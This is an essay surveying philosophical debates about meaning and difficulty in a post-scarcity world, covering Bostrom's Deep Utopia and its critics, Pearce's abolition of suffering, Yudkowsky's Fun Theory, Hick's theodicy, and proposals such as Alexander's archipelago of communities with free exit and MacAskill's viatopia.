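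He then asks why a person must produce good, when she could also be directed towards it by being virtuous and by loving and appreciating the good things around her, which would be easier in a world with more of them. This is at least plausible for love between people, since a mother whose grown-up children are all thriving doesn't love them less than one whose children need rescuing. But we may admire love partly because it would lead to action if action were needed, and someone who had spent a thousand years appreciating things would never have had a chance to find out whether her love would lead her to act.

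Bostrom's own theory is that meaning is an encompassing, transcendental purpose. Chace explains that a purpose is encompassing if it takes up a lot of a person's time and energy, and transcendental if it serves something beyond her everyday life. Chace attributes these conditions to Metz, but Hammerton credits the theory to Bostrom. Hammerton notes that a life can be meaningful on this theory without producing any good. A monk who spends his days in prayer could have such a life, and he would have as much to do in a solved world as he has now.

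Theories like Metz's make meaning partly a matter of fact, so feeling that one's life has meaning isn't enough. If meaning were only a feeling, people with autopotency could have as much of it as they liked. *Deep Utopia* gives no final answer, because the dean stops the last lecture. One student complains that the answer "got lost in the literary upholstery".

### What reviewers found missing

Hammerton's main criticism is that Bostrom doesn't say how to weigh one kind of value against another. Bostrom suggests that life in deep utopia might lack some meaning but have enough pleasure and beauty to make up for it. We can't judge whether it would without knowing how much meaning is worth how much pleasure. Bostrom also doesn't defend his theory of meaning systematically against its rivals.

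Hammerton replies on Bostrom's behalf that the book was never meant to go deeply into the technical theory of value. Bostrom had told Greenberg something similar. He didn't set out to argue for a thesis, but hoped that people who one day had to decide what kind of future to build, perhaps in an AI company or a government, would read the book first and approach the decision with an open and generous attitude. That explains why the book doesn't do the weighing. But those people would then have to do it themselves, and the book gives them a better list of what to weigh but no method for weighing it.

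Alexander doubts that sport would survive. He imagines a future in which science fully understands weightlifters' genes and training, so a computer can predict exactly how much each of them will lift in two years. The few people with the best genes compete to follow the programme perfectly, and one loses because he missed a session to attend his mother's funeral. If people live in robot bodies, the athlete with the best body wins. Organisers could ban unfair advantages, but Alexander thinks it would be hard even to define them.

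The book's best reply is that a goal can include any restriction people like. Lifters could agree not to consult the computer, just as golfers agree not to carry the ball. Alexander expects that enforcing such rules would take a surveillance state, and he may be right about competitions between strangers. His objection is weaker for people who don't compete for rank. Most people who enter a marathon know they won't win. A computer that predicted their times to the second would spoil the suspense for some of them, but it wouldn't make the run pointless.

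Alexander raises a similar difficulty for religion. If superintelligent people found out which religion was true, worship might become as routine as filing a tax return, and if none was true, believers would lose their reason to worship. Honouring a grandmother is less vulnerable to this problem because it doesn't depend on any mystery. Alexander also complains that none of the book's many stories is set in utopia, though he isn't sure he could write such a story himself. Bostrom has no answer to this in the book. But as Holden Karnofsky argued, good places can make dull reading, so the missing stories are weak evidence against the life Bostrom describes.

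In *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Bostrom asks how people very like himself, left-leaning academics in rich Western countries, would want to live in such a world. Many people in the past would have cared more about honour, conquest, or having a vast number of descendants. Hanson thinks future beings will differ from us at least as much as those people did, and he would rather know what those beings would do. He compares Bostrom to people in the Soviet Union who, he says, expected aliens to be communists because aliens would be clever.

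This objection would be serious if Bostrom were making a forecast, but he was mainly asking what present values amount to when nothing practical depends on them. He also expects values to change, and told Greenberg that people might have to give some up. His last layer has room for some of Hanson's examples, such as honour, which fits among the purposes that come from communities and traditions. Conquest doesn't fit because it needs victims, and no solved world could satisfy everyone who wanted it.

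McCluskey agrees with Hanson about culture, and expects his own feelings about purpose would change greatly if he lived for millions of years. He thinks Bostrom passed too quickly over a better argument, which is that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, and a person without that attachment would lose little in a solved world. Perhaps the best reply is that Bostrom's layers of pleasure and contemplation would serve such a person well. But McCluskey is right that his argument changes the problem. If people can outgrow the need for purpose, or if some cultures never encouraged it, the elaborate work of creating purposes may be a service to people who can't or won't give up that need.

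Hanson also complains that Bostrom brings up Thomas Malthus, who argued that population tends to grow until it uses up any surplus, but doesn't explain how a utopia would avoid this. The wish for countless descendants, one of Hanson's examples, would make the danger worse. Bostrom can reply that he has assumed good government, since *New Book Summary* sets aside the problems of coordination on the way to utopia. That is fair in a thought experiment about values, but it leaves open how many children people could have in a solved world, where raising children is one of the purposes most likely to survive.

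### Bostrom's later remarks

Since 2025, Bostrom has talked more bluntly about the end of work. Futurism's *Philosopher's Groan* quotes him as saying "The goal is full unemployment", and reports that he said people would need a different basis for their self-worth. He hoped they would look back on the lives of 2025 with horror. By May 2026, according to Index.vn's *AI poses existential risk to humanity as technology advances rapidly*, he was calling the present economy "partial slavery" and proposing a "great retirement" in which people would turn to aesthetic, spiritual or creative activities. In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, an interview with Steven Levy, he discussed his recent paper, which suggests that a small chance of AI killing everyone might be worth taking because advanced AI might also free people from death by ageing and disease.

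Retirement is a good model of shallow redundancy but a poor one of deep redundancy, because retired people still have to exercise to stay fit, and their grandchildren may still need their help after school.

Bostrom came closer to the deeper problem when he talked to Bi about his own profession. Since his late teens, he has thought that philosophy has a deadline, because AIs or enhanced humans would eventually do it much better. He therefore chose questions where an answer now might make a difference and left the eternal ones for later. But he wasn't sure that people with very long lives should want all the answers at once. Ignorance might become scarce, and they might save some for a special occasion, like a bottle of vintage champagne. Nobody would stop them from getting the answers early, so a philosopher who wanted to work on a saved question would have to make not asking the machine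 part of the goal, as Greta does with her Japanese.

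## The case for removing hardship or changing people instead

Greta has to turn down a language she could have overnight, and most of the other designs also require people to go without some kind of help. The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering, a wish Yudkowsky hesitated to share, and thinks people would still have reasons to act once suffering was gone. He proposed abolishing it in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, an online essay he published in 1995 and updated in 2007, according to EA Forum's *Flourishing futures*.

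Yudkowsky's *Serious Stories* quotes Pearce's prediction that genetic engineering and nanotechnology will end suffering in every creature that can feel, and that the world's last unpleasant experience will have an exact date. Pain and low mood evolved because they helped genes to spread, and Pearce sees no reason to keep them once people can replace them with "heritable gradients of bliss". Everyone would always feel well, but sometimes better than usual, and these differences would motivate them to act.

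### How people could want things without pain

Suppose a woman's feelings now run from −10 to 10. Leaving her hand on a hot stove feels like −8 and taking it off feels like 2, so she takes it off. If Pearce's engineers add 20 to every feeling, leaving it on feels like 12 and taking it off feels like 22, so she still gains ten points by moving her hand.

This works exactly for an ideally rational agent, which picks the option with the highest expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. If you add a constant *c* to the value of every outcome, then E[*u* + *c*] = E[*u*] + *c* for every option, so the best option stays the same. Yudkowsky notes that even adding a trillion leaves you with mathematically the same utility function.

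People aren't built this way, because human brains have separate circuits for positive and negative feedback and because people get used to things. After a few years, a woman whose worst feeling is a 12 might find 12 unbearable. Pearce's engineers would have to remove that tendency too, so that every roast goose was as delightful as the last. Yudkowsky guessed that they could, but he worried that this came close to removing boredom, which he thought people need. To avoid this, he suggested that an old pleasure could stay as strong as ever while people still felt an urge to look for better ones.

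A commenter in *Pain Is the Only School-Teacher* (2020), a Hacker News discussion of an essay by the writer Gwern, raised a different problem. If feelings ran from 0 to 2 instead of from −1 to 1, a burn would be a smaller pleasure rather than a pain, and people might burn themselves on purpose to enjoy the rebound. An ideal agent wouldn't, because it would lose as much pleasure from the burn as it gained from the recovery. But a creature that responds to changes in how it feels, as humans partly do, might well be tempted.

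The replacement for pain would also have to get people's attention. One of Yudkowsky's readers thought the worst thing about pain is how hard it is to ignore. A person can learn to sleep through the noise of a ship's engine room but can't ignore a stubbed toe. Yudkowsky guessed that an urge not to do certain things could replace pain without the intolerable feeling. If the urge is too weak, people will leave their hands on hot stoves, but an urge strong enough to keep them safe may bring back some of what was bad about pain.

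*Objections*, on Pearce's website HedWeb, addresses the worry that people would get stuck in a state that was pleasant but far from the best. It replies that even such a state would be far better than the present one, and that societies can get stuck without altering anyone's brain. It also claims that raising the activity of dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation, would make people want things more and find more kinds of activity rewarding. As evidence, it cites drugs that block one type of dopamine receptor, which reduce motivation and the search for novelty. This doesn't show that people with more dopamine activity would do better things, and HedWeb claims only that they would be less likely to get stuck.

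Novelty, difficulty, real choices and the possibility of failure could all survive under Pearce's proposal. A composer could still work on an opera for nine years and fail. The opera would be just as bad as it would be today, but she would still feel good, only less so than if it had succeeded. Pearce and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mostly about how failure should feel.

Grief is harder to reconcile with Pearce's proposal. If the composer's son died, her mood might drop from 28 to 12, and she would still feel better than almost anyone alive today. She might miss him, talk about him and change her life because of him. Many people would still think she ought to feel terrible, whether or not the feeling does any good. Pearce could reply that a society able to redesign moods could also prevent most early deaths, but it couldn't prevent every loss, since people would still leave each other.

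Bastian (2018), in *The Other Side of Happiness*, mentions Pearce's essay while complaining that people rarely ask what would happen if they actually maximised pleasure and got rid of pain. The question is fair, but experience can't settle it, because everyone who has found that happiness needs some hardship had the kind of brain Pearce proposes to replace.

### Peer and his passions

Pearce would change how people feel about what happens to them. Another option is to change what they want. Peer, the carver of chair legs whom Bostrom discusses, does this to himself in Egan's *Permutation City* (1994). His mind runs as software in surroundings he controls. He gives himself one passion after another, and while a passion lasts he wants nothing else.

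Peer is never bored and never feels useless. Nobody else has to withhold help from him, leave a danger in his way, or get hurt to make his life interesting. His work even takes skill. If the problem is that people with nothing to do will be unhappy, Peer has solved it more easily than any society of games or artificial purposes could.

But Peer has lost a way of finding out that a hobby is wrong for him. Someone who takes up woodwork today may discover after a month that he doesn't care for it. Peer can't learn this from his own enthusiasm, because he would have been just as enthusiastic about sorting gravel. And if he can edit his affections as easily as his hobbies, his friends can't count on him to care about them next year.

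In the novel, Peer sets up an experience that returns everything, including his own state of mind, to exactly where it began. He realises that he could repeat it for ever, or run it once and shut himself down, and lose nothing either way. Someone who cares only about how each moment feels may agree with him. For anyone else, this is a good reason to doubt that contentment is enough, because a life that is still developing would lose something by stopping.

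### Environments before minds

Yudkowsky answered this kind of proposal in *Changing Emotions*, a post from January 2009. He called a future with new emotions "fine and desirable", but he thought people underestimated how hard it would be to get there.

Yudkowsky's example was a man who says he would like to be a woman for a week. Even changing only his body would require remapping the parts of his brain that sense and move it, or a master of martial arts would wake up clumsy. If the change reached his desires and ways of thinking, Yudkowsky doubted that the woman who woke up would still be the same person. A gradual change might help, but evolution never tested the brains in between, so somebody would have to design every stage. The woman might also be unable to make sense of memories that depended on circuits she no longer had. To remain himself, the man would need both kinds of circuit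 at once, which no human brain has ever had.

In one respect this is an easy case, because billions of women already exist and society has a place for them, whereas nobody has tested a mind with a newly invented passion. Several readers disputed Yudkowsky's view of male and female brains, but his argument depends only on the weaker claim that wants are hard to separate from skills and memories.

This argument underlies the rule in *31 Laws of Fun* that surroundings should change before minds. The rule also puts small mental changes before large ones. In a world without problems, it favours giving people something difficult to do over editing them so that they no longer want challenges.

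Most of the support for this rule is practical. A transgender reader reported having to learn to run again after starting hormones, and then spending about a year with a body that didn't match the brain's map of it. The reader would have been equally happy to change mind or body, and chose the body because it was much easier. Someone who reasons this way doesn't object in principle to altering minds, and the practical reasons will weaken as the technology improves. Yudkowsky didn't think people could keep exactly their present emotions forever.

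One of Yudkowsky's reasons would still apply with better technology. "Make the wrong shift," he wrote, "and you won't want to change back." Someone who edits her own desires judges the result by the new ones and will probably approve, so she is less likely to notice a mistake than if she had moved to a city she hated. A more skilful engineer would carry out the change more accurately but would still need to know which changes were good. Yudkowsky ended the post by asking for a way to tell, without offering one. So the rule is mostly caution, but it includes the principle that you can't justify a change of values by pointing to how satisfied people are afterwards.

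One reader proposed a safety switch that would let you live with a new emotion for an hour, or perhaps a hundred years, and then automatically return you to your old self with your memories as nearly intact as possible. Your old self could then decide whether the new emotion had been an improvement. This deals with part of the problem, but Yudkowsky had already asked why the altered person should be bound by an earlier wish to go back. She may see the switch as you would see a stranger's plan to replace you.

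The same reader made a better objection to putting environments first. People have already changed their surroundings enormously while keeping their old emotions, and he didn't think it had gone well. A world that needs nobody's work would be another enormous change, and people's feelings evolved for a world where effort was necessary, so leaving minds alone isn't obviously the cautious choice.

### Answering for failures that someone could have prevented

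If designers leave minds as they are and keep life difficult, some people will fail, and some failures will hurt them. Suppose a rich town leaves the railing off its harbour wall because people enjoy having to watch their step, and a girl falls and breaks her back. Towns today can say that they didn't foresee such an accident or that they spent the money on a hospital, but this town has neither excuse, because it foresaw the accident and had plenty of railings. Its people owe the girl an explanation because they decided that the wall was better without one.

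A superintelligence that chose the rules of a whole world would be answerable for everything that went wrong there. One of Yudkowsky's readers mentioned Orson Scott Card's *The Worthing Saga*, in which people with special powers protect everyone else from pain, then stop because they decide that a world like that has no stories. Even if the world gains from this, they are answerable for the pain they could have prevented, such as when a child burns her hand the next morning.

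The designer could say that it only allowed the accident, and people often do think causing harm is worse than allowing it. But that excuse suits a passer-by better than someone who built the wall and chose its height. A better reply is that governments already let people climb mountains and race motorcycles, and few of us blame a government when a climber falls. But a government today can usually prevent these deaths only by banning the sport. If a machine could catch every climber who slipped without stopping anybody from climbing, catching them would remove only the danger, and the designer would have to argue that the danger was worth the deaths.

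Nobody needs to apologize for someone's loss at chess, but the objection becomes serious when failure does lasting harm, and more serious when it harms someone who wasn't taking part. If the girl's brother had dared her to run along the wall, he would have had the thrill while she got hurt.

### The same defence made for God

Religious thinkers have long faced this objection, because they believe that an all-powerful and loving God lets people suffer. John Hick, an English philosopher of religion, gave one of the best-known replies in *Evil and the God of Love* (1966). He borrowed the poet John Keats's description of the world as a place of "soul-making". Hick argued that God could have made people good from the start, but that goodness is worth more when people develop it through their own choices while facing real difficulties. He concluded that we should judge the world by whether it helps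 people grow rather than by how comfortable it is.

Hick asked readers to imagine a world in which nobody could be harmed. A man who fell from a steeple would float to the ground, and a thief would leave his victims no poorer. No action could be wrong because of the harm it did, and nobody would need courage or kindness. Yudkowsky had a similar worry about help that makes choices irrelevant, but he drew no religious conclusion from it.

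Critics of Hick answer that suffering isn't distributed as if it were meant to improve anyone. Babies die before they can develop a character, and some adults are so badly hurt that they never recover. Hick admitted this was a mystery. He suggested that if suffering always did people good, nobody would feel compassion for those who suffer. He also believed that people finish developing morally in an afterlife.

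Fun Theory was partly Yudkowsky's reply to defences of this kind, since he thought a world designed for freedom and self-reliance would be far better than this one. In *Serious Stories* he added that, since no God designed the world, we have no reason to expect it to contain exactly the right amount of pain. It would then have either too much or too little, and too little seems unlikely. One reader noted that, conversely, if a completed Fun Theory turned out to describe the world we already live in, that would be surprising evidence for God.

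Yudkowsky's reply is a good argument against the amount and kind of hardship in the present world, but not against Hick's claim that some hardship is good for people. Yudkowsky's preferred future, which keeps broken legs and broken hearts, needs a defence similar to Hick's. His designer has an easier task than Hick's God because it can rule out the worst injuries and keep penalties in proportion to mistakes. But it can't appeal to mystery. If the girl's parents asked why the wall had no railing, nobody would accept that the reasons were beyond human understanding.

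Defending hardship because it builds character is also circular. Courage and compassion are valuable largely because the world contains danger and suffering. Lighting fires to make sure a town always has brave firefighters would defeat the purpose of having them. Hick could say that these virtues are good in themselves, and perhaps they are, but then he has to explain why they are worth more than the injuries they help prevent.

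### What a defender of difficulty has to show

Anyone who wants to keep a hardship has to show that a less harmful alternative wouldn't provide the same benefits. If the townspeople want to develop good balance, they can put a net under the wall. If they want to care about falling, Pearce's gradients might be enough. They may answer that they value real danger, which a net would take away. But then they have to show that danger is good in itself, not merely that it tends to accompany skill and excitement.

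The defender also has to show that the losses are limited. In *Serious Stories*, Yudkowsky cites an experimental rule that losing something hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as gaining it pleases. If someone plays for equal stakes, her wins make up for her losses only if she wins at least two thirds of the time at a ratio of 2, or about 71% at a ratio of 2.5. In a contest between two people, the average player wins half the time. So a society that ran on such contests would produce more disappointment than joy, unless people enjoyed playing enough to make up for it.

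Limiting the penalty for each mistake doesn't limit how much one person can lose over a lifetime. Yudkowsky himself wrote about people ground down by weariness and small daily inconveniences until they think of suicide. None of those inconveniences would break a rule that penalties stay in proportion to mistakes. A designer would have to watch for people who keep failing and help them in time, even if that weakened the idea that they controlled their own lives.

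Finally, the people who bear the losses should either benefit from them or agree to them. A climber who breaks her leg on a route she chose has no complaint against the designer, and the same might be true of someone who chose to live in a society with dangerous mountains. But a girl has a very good complaint if her injury taught the rest of the town compassion and she neither agreed to it nor benefited from it.

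Children can't consent in advance, which is also a problem for Pearce because he wants the changes to be heritable. Parents in his world would decide that their children could never feel grief as we know it, and parents who refused the changes would decide that their children could. Either choice could be wrong, but the mistakes would not be equally bad. Some children will have suffered for nothing if the defenders of difficulty are wrong, whereas if Pearce is wrong, the children will be happy but may lack something they can't recognise as missing.

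## Letting people choose their own level of difficulty

Pearce's life without suffering and Yudkowsky's life with challenges are both meant for everybody. In *Local Ordinances of Fun* (2012), Alicorn, a regular writer on LessWrong, objected to having one set of rules for everyone. She went through Yudkowsky's 31 laws and picked out the ones she would dislike living under. She didn't offer a better list because she doubted that any list would suit everybody. If people had to obey a flawed list forever, some would have to choose between a world that was wrong for them and having their minds altered to fit it.

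### One reader's objections to the laws

Yudkowsky hoped that people would come to live by their own strength, using tools they could make themselves. Alicorn, in the discussion below her post, said that others were welcome to do this, but it didn't appeal to her and she objected to enforcing it. She liked using tools to do the things she was good at, and didn't want to "eat bugs for fifty years in a fake savannah" while she worked out how to fire cooking pots. If she wanted to play the flute now, she didn't want to wait until flute-whittling came up on her schedule in her seventeenth century. She also pointed out that people in the ancestral environment listened to music that others played and carried things in baskets that others wove.

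Her whole reply to the law about pleasant surprises was a long scream. She minded people keeping things from her for her own enjoyment, and once walked out of a television programme a friend was showing her so she could look up what happened. She didn't much mind coming across unexpected blueberries at a farmers' market, because she was free to inspect the whole market whenever she liked.

Alicorn's most general argument was that if a superintelligence forbids something, people will know somebody is to blame, because somebody believed in a law of fun and programmed it in. An AI that could get her out of trouble but left her to struggle would make her feel the way busywork at school had. She planned to try making butter eventually, but was glad she didn't have to make it whenever she wanted scrambled eggs.

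One reader told her she was an anomaly. Another answered that people who are anomalous in some direction aren't rare, and that any of the laws might make somebody scream. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose each law is intolerable to 5% of people, and dislike of one law is independent of dislike of another. The share who can accept all 31 is 0.95³¹, or about 20%, so four people in five would find at least one law intolerable. Real dislikes probably overlap, which would lower the share who object to at least one law, but a long list still needs very wide agreement on every item.

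Other readers thought Alicorn was comparing the laws with the comforts she already had. She doesn't find life unbearable today without the restaurants and instruments of the far future, so she might not mind working for those. People from our time could keep the tools they already have and only have to make the new ones. This would spare her the bugs, but a machine would still be withholding things she wanted and it could easily give her.

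Another suggestion was to fit the rules to each person without letting the person choose them. Someone who only wants to play the flute would be given a flute at the start and earn all her other rewards by playing. But whoever wrote her rules would need to know her very well, and Yudkowsky wanted uniform rules partly to avoid help tailored to individuals.

One of Alicorn's readers pointed out that if different people live by different rules, something still has to determine which rules each person lives by. He wasn't sure that people should pick for themselves. Another reader, Vladimir Nesov, said that Yudkowsky's laws train people to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias and were never rules for an AI to enforce. He said a programmer should give an AI a way of working out the rules, not the rules themselves.

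### Many communities and a right to leave

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, whose idea Danaher borrowed for his virtual utopia, proposed a rule for choosing between rules. He listed people as different as Ludwig Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and doubted that one kind of life could be best for all of them.

Nozick asked readers to imagine that they could create any world they liked, including its inhabitants. The inhabitants have the same power, so they can imagine a better world and move there. If you create a world where everyone serves you, your servants will leave. You end up living with people who also want to live with you, because a world lasts only if nobody in it can imagine another that they would prefer and whose inhabitants would want to stay.

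In the real world, people would have to found communities instead of imagining them. Nozick thought a community could be as strict as its members liked, provided it didn't force anyone to join. He admitted that real communities interfere with each other, that people can't easily find out about all of them, and that some communities would prefer that their children not know about the others.

Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) adds a central power to deal with such problems. He started from a problem like Yudkowsky's corridor past the enemies. While he was on a diet, his colleagues kept leaving open boxes of free doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and he knew he would take at least one. A group, unlike one person, can respond to such a temptation by founding a place with a rule against leaving doughnuts out.

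In Alexander's story, a wizard reveals an unsettled archipelago and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Each colony has a charter, and people join only if they agree with it. A central government called UniGov prevents wars and stops colonies from polluting each other or pushing their culture on each other. For example, nobody may import televisions into a colony that wants to live without modern technology.

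UniGov's main job is to protect children and anyone who wants to leave their colony. A person who wants to leave can get a free ticket out at the nearest embassy. If her neighbours use the slightest coercion to keep her, UniGov burns their city. Every child has to take a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other colonies and how to reach them. People who move away to avoid paying for benefits they have already received may have to pay extra tax.

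Under this arrangement, Alicorn could have her tools and her plot summaries while people on another island whittled flutes. No designer would have to decide how much difficulty is good for people in general.

### A settlement without machines

Suppose two hundred adults found a farming settlement in a mountain valley. Their charter forbids help from any machine they couldn't build themselves. Marta joins at twenty-five. In her fourth winter there, blight destroys the potatoes, and by February she is cold, hungry and ready to leave.

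Under Alexander's rules, she can be warm and fed by the next day. No hardship in the valley can last much longer than a day for anyone willing to leave, so free exit is itself a bypass. The settlers have kept the machines out of the valley, but they can get everything the machines provide through the embassy.

How much this matters depends on why Marta came. If she wanted to live off land she had cleared, among people doing the same, she can't get that at the embassy, and leaving means she has failed. Marathon runners can step off the course whenever they like, and few people think this spoils the race. But if she wanted her survival to depend on her own work, the embassy has taken that away, even in years when she never thinks of going there.

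One of Alicorn's readers thought a utopia should let him limit his own powers for a while but never impose limits on him. He would turn off his anti-gravity device to climb a mountain, as long as he could turn it back on at any moment. Alicorn agreed. For people like them, being able to bypass a difficulty makes it acceptable, and the bypass removes only the danger, which they may never have wanted.

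Leaving the valley would be harder for Marta than turning on a device, because her friends and her house are there. Alexander himself doubted that people make much use of exit. An American who dislikes her state's policies can drive to another state and rent a room, but few people move for political reasons, because they have property, family, friends and jobs where they are. After superintelligence, nobody would need the job and anyone could replace the house, but friends and family would be as strong a reason to stay as before. These ties make exit less tempting as a bypass but also less useful as protection, since Marta might stay in a place that was bad for her because her sister wouldn't leave.

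Her decision affects the other settlers too. If the spring ploughing takes at least a hundred and fifty people and sixty leave in February, the remaining hundred and forty can't plant enough to live on. Anyone who expects this has a reason to go before the others do, so one bad winter could end a settlement that most of its members wanted to keep. The settlers might want a binding commitment even if each trusted their own resolve.

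Suppose that Marta's neighbours have a daughter, Ines, who was born in the valley. Her parents accepted the rules because they wanted the life that the rules make possible, much as Suits's players do. Ines never accepted them. She carries water from the well because there is no other water, like the farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine.

Alexander's class would teach Ines that other places exist, but it wouldn't help her if she caught meningitis at five. He gives UniGov strict laws on child-rearing, and a case like the valley would show how strict they are. Ines hasn't agreed to the risk and doesn't benefit from it, so she should get modern treatment whatever her parents think. The valley would then need quick access to a modern hospital, at least for children, and adults would know it was there when they had a toothache. If Ines spends a year elsewhere as an adult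 and decides to come back, she will be in something like her parents' position. But by then all her friends will live in the valley, and she will have spent her childhood learning skills of little use elsewhere.

### Three ways of binding yourself

The settlers could ask the superintelligence to refuse their later requests for help. This partly answers Alicorn's complaint about blame, since Marta would have only herself to blame for the refusal. The settlers might agree to wait a week between asking to leave and leaving, commit to staying for five years, or give up the right to leave.

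| What happens to Marta | Free exit | One-week wait | Five-year term | Irrevocable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She despairs for three days after the crop fails | She may leave before it passes | She is still there when it passes | She stays | She stays |
| Her appendix bursts | She gets treatment in time | She may die waiting | She may die | She may die |
| During her second year, she decides she wants a different life | She leaves the next day | She leaves in a week | She waits three to four years | She never leaves |

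A cooling-off period helps distinguish a passing mood from a settled wish. But it restores very little difficulty, because a week is short compared with a hungry winter, and it doesn't guarantee that anyone will be there for the ploughing. It also needs an exception for emergencies, and somebody has to decide what counts as one. If hunger counts, a failed crop is hardly a threat. The settlers could agree beforehand that machines will step in only when someone is likely to die or suffer permanent injury. They would still face cold, hard work and lost harvests, but wouldn't have to let anyone die to preserve the difficulty.

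A fixed term would let the settlers plan, and Marta would have to learn to store potatoes properly because for years asking for help wouldn't work. But it would also be harder on her if she changed her mind. Five years is about 6% of an eighty-year life but only 0.5% of a thousand-year one, so a society that had cured ageing could reasonably set much longer terms than ours could.

Longer lives have the opposite effect on irrevocable choices. If Marta gives up exit at twenty-five, she commits 55 years of an eighty-year life or 975 years of a thousand-year one, and by her ninth century she may have very little in common with the woman who made the promise. An irrevocable choice also requires everyone else to stand by when they could save her, which was the problem with Bostrom's zones and the climber in the crevasse. If she kept renewing a five-year term instead, she could have nearly the same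 life and still stop if it turned out to be a mistake.

### Leaving the design until later

Some writers think it is too early to settle such questions. Yudkowsky proposed a way to put them off in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A superintelligence would work out what people would want if they were better informed, thought faster, were more like the people they hoped to be, and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on the wishes that people turned out to share. Better-informed people might still disagree about how much difficulty is good for them, but agree that each person should choose. In that case, the superintelligence would set up something like Nozick's framework, without its programmers having to decide this beforehand.

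This still takes something away from people, because the machine would work out the conclusion of an argument they might have preferred to have themselves. Someone who values the process as well as the result could reasonably object. The philosopher Will MacAskill leaves more of the work to people. In *Viatopia* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to superintelligence, he defines viatopia as an intermediate state of society that is on course for a nearly ideal future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares humanity to travellers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

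MacAskill rejects aiming at a particular utopia because past utopias often look terrible to later generations. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time won't be enough when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. His provisional list of good conditions includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, keeping many futures possible, and helping people reflect on their values. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in February 2026, he argued that making today's best guesses permanent could lock in mistakes nobody can see yet.

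Keeping many futures possible is a good reason to prefer a renewable term to an irrevocable choice, and to be wary of Pearce's heritable changes unless later generations could undo them. But people would have to live in viatopia while they reflected, perhaps for centuries, and somebody would have to decide how readily machines helped them. If machines gave everyone instant help for a hundred years, few people might remember what the alternative was like. A few valleys like Marta's would preserve that knowledge. A reader of Forethought's newsletter suggested that society should never give a final answer to the question of how to live. People would then always have one hard question left, as long as they didn't ask a superintelligence to settle it.

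MacAskill is cautious partly because a pleasant future could easily fall short of eutopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use Yudkowsky's term more narrowly than he did, to mean a future at least 90% as good as the best one humanity could feasibly achieve. They use gambles to compare the value of futures. A eutopia is more than twice as good as another future if a fifty-fifty gamble between eutopia and early extinction is better than a guarantee of the other future.

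"No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and can choose from many groups and cultures, which sounds a lot like the Archipelago. The paper argues that even this future could lose most of its possible value, for example if people were wrong about what makes a life go well. If only conscious experience matters, lives full of striving and achievement waste resources that could have supported beings in constant bliss, but if knowledge, friendship and autonomy matter too, a future full of blissful machines could miss almost everything worth having. The paper also mentions the risk that a society might let some suffering continue out of respect for autonomy when suffering matters far more.

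On this view, letting everyone choose is a hedge. Suppose half of all resources go to communities of strivers and half to bliss, and one of the two turns out to be worthless. Humanity then gets half of the possible value, which is much better than betting everything on the wrong answer but well short of 90%. People who accept this way of measuring value might want to find the right answer before dividing up the resources. According to a comment in *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, though, a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value needn't be barren. Marta's valley might be a very good place to live even if someone could have built something much better.

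### Communities where nobody has to compromise

In *Characterising utopia* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo wanted people to have goals they would struggle with, because reaching them is more fulfilling than reaching goals that take no effort. He added that some people would rather look for peace and self-knowledge than strive continuously. He also wanted long lives to be very hard to ruin irreversibly, which counts against letting Marta permanently give up the option to exit.

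Ngo complained that people who imagine the future of technology focus on individuals, although most people say that their relationships are what make their lives meaningful. He worried that when people spend less time getting what they need, they can become more individualistic and have more time to compete for status. He didn't know how to prevent this. Free exit could make it worse, since people who can move to an island they like better have less reason to make up after a quarrel with a friend.

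David Manheim and a co-author made a related complaint in "A Conservative Vision For AI Alignment", posted on LessWrong in August 2025. They feared that AI built to satisfy preferences would produce adaptable, modular cultures in which nobody ever had to compromise. They thought personal growth would suffer and status would become merely cosmetic. In their view, conflicts between people's values help give life meaning, so AI should help communities maintain their norms and work through disputes rather than eliminate them.

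This is a good objection to the Archipelago, because disagreements between neighbours create difficulty that nobody has to design. If Marta wants to graze sheep where another settler wants to plant an orchard, what happens to the field depends on how well they handle the dispute. There will be fewer of these problems to solve if anyone who loses such an argument can leave at once for a valley full of people who agree with her. But some conflicts only wear people down, and it would be cruel to make a lesbian teenager stay in a strict religious community for the sake of everyone's personal growth.

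One reader replied that coherent extrapolated volition was meant to help resolve conflicts efficiently and could let people resolve them on their own where that mattered. Manheim answered that a solution might destroy what people value if it bypasses their own efforts to solve the problem. He had written elsewhere about the benefits of avoiding conflict, and wasn't praising it in general.

Another reader thought that the plan ignored competition. He expected communities that kept their old limits to lose resources to those that adapted, unless AI progressed slowly or a single power protected them. He also doubted that conservatives wanted an unbeatable enforcer of norms. The same objection applies to Marta's valley. Neighbours with superintelligent machines could take or buy the land, so the settlers can farm by hand, as they have chosen to, only while someone much stronger protects them.

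### What the heads of AI companies expect

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that it is probably a mistake to believe a task is meaningless because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them much. He might spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster without caring that someone else is much better at it. He thought that meaning comes mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on a very difficult project. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that society would have to stop tying people's self-worth to the economic value they produce, and that it might handle the change badly.

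His cycling example works, as golf does, because the activity is part of the goal. It is less convincing for the projects he had in mind, such as research. As in Yudkowsky's example of curing cancer, someone looking for a treatment usually wants patients to have it, so she has little reason to continue once a machine can find it in an afternoon.

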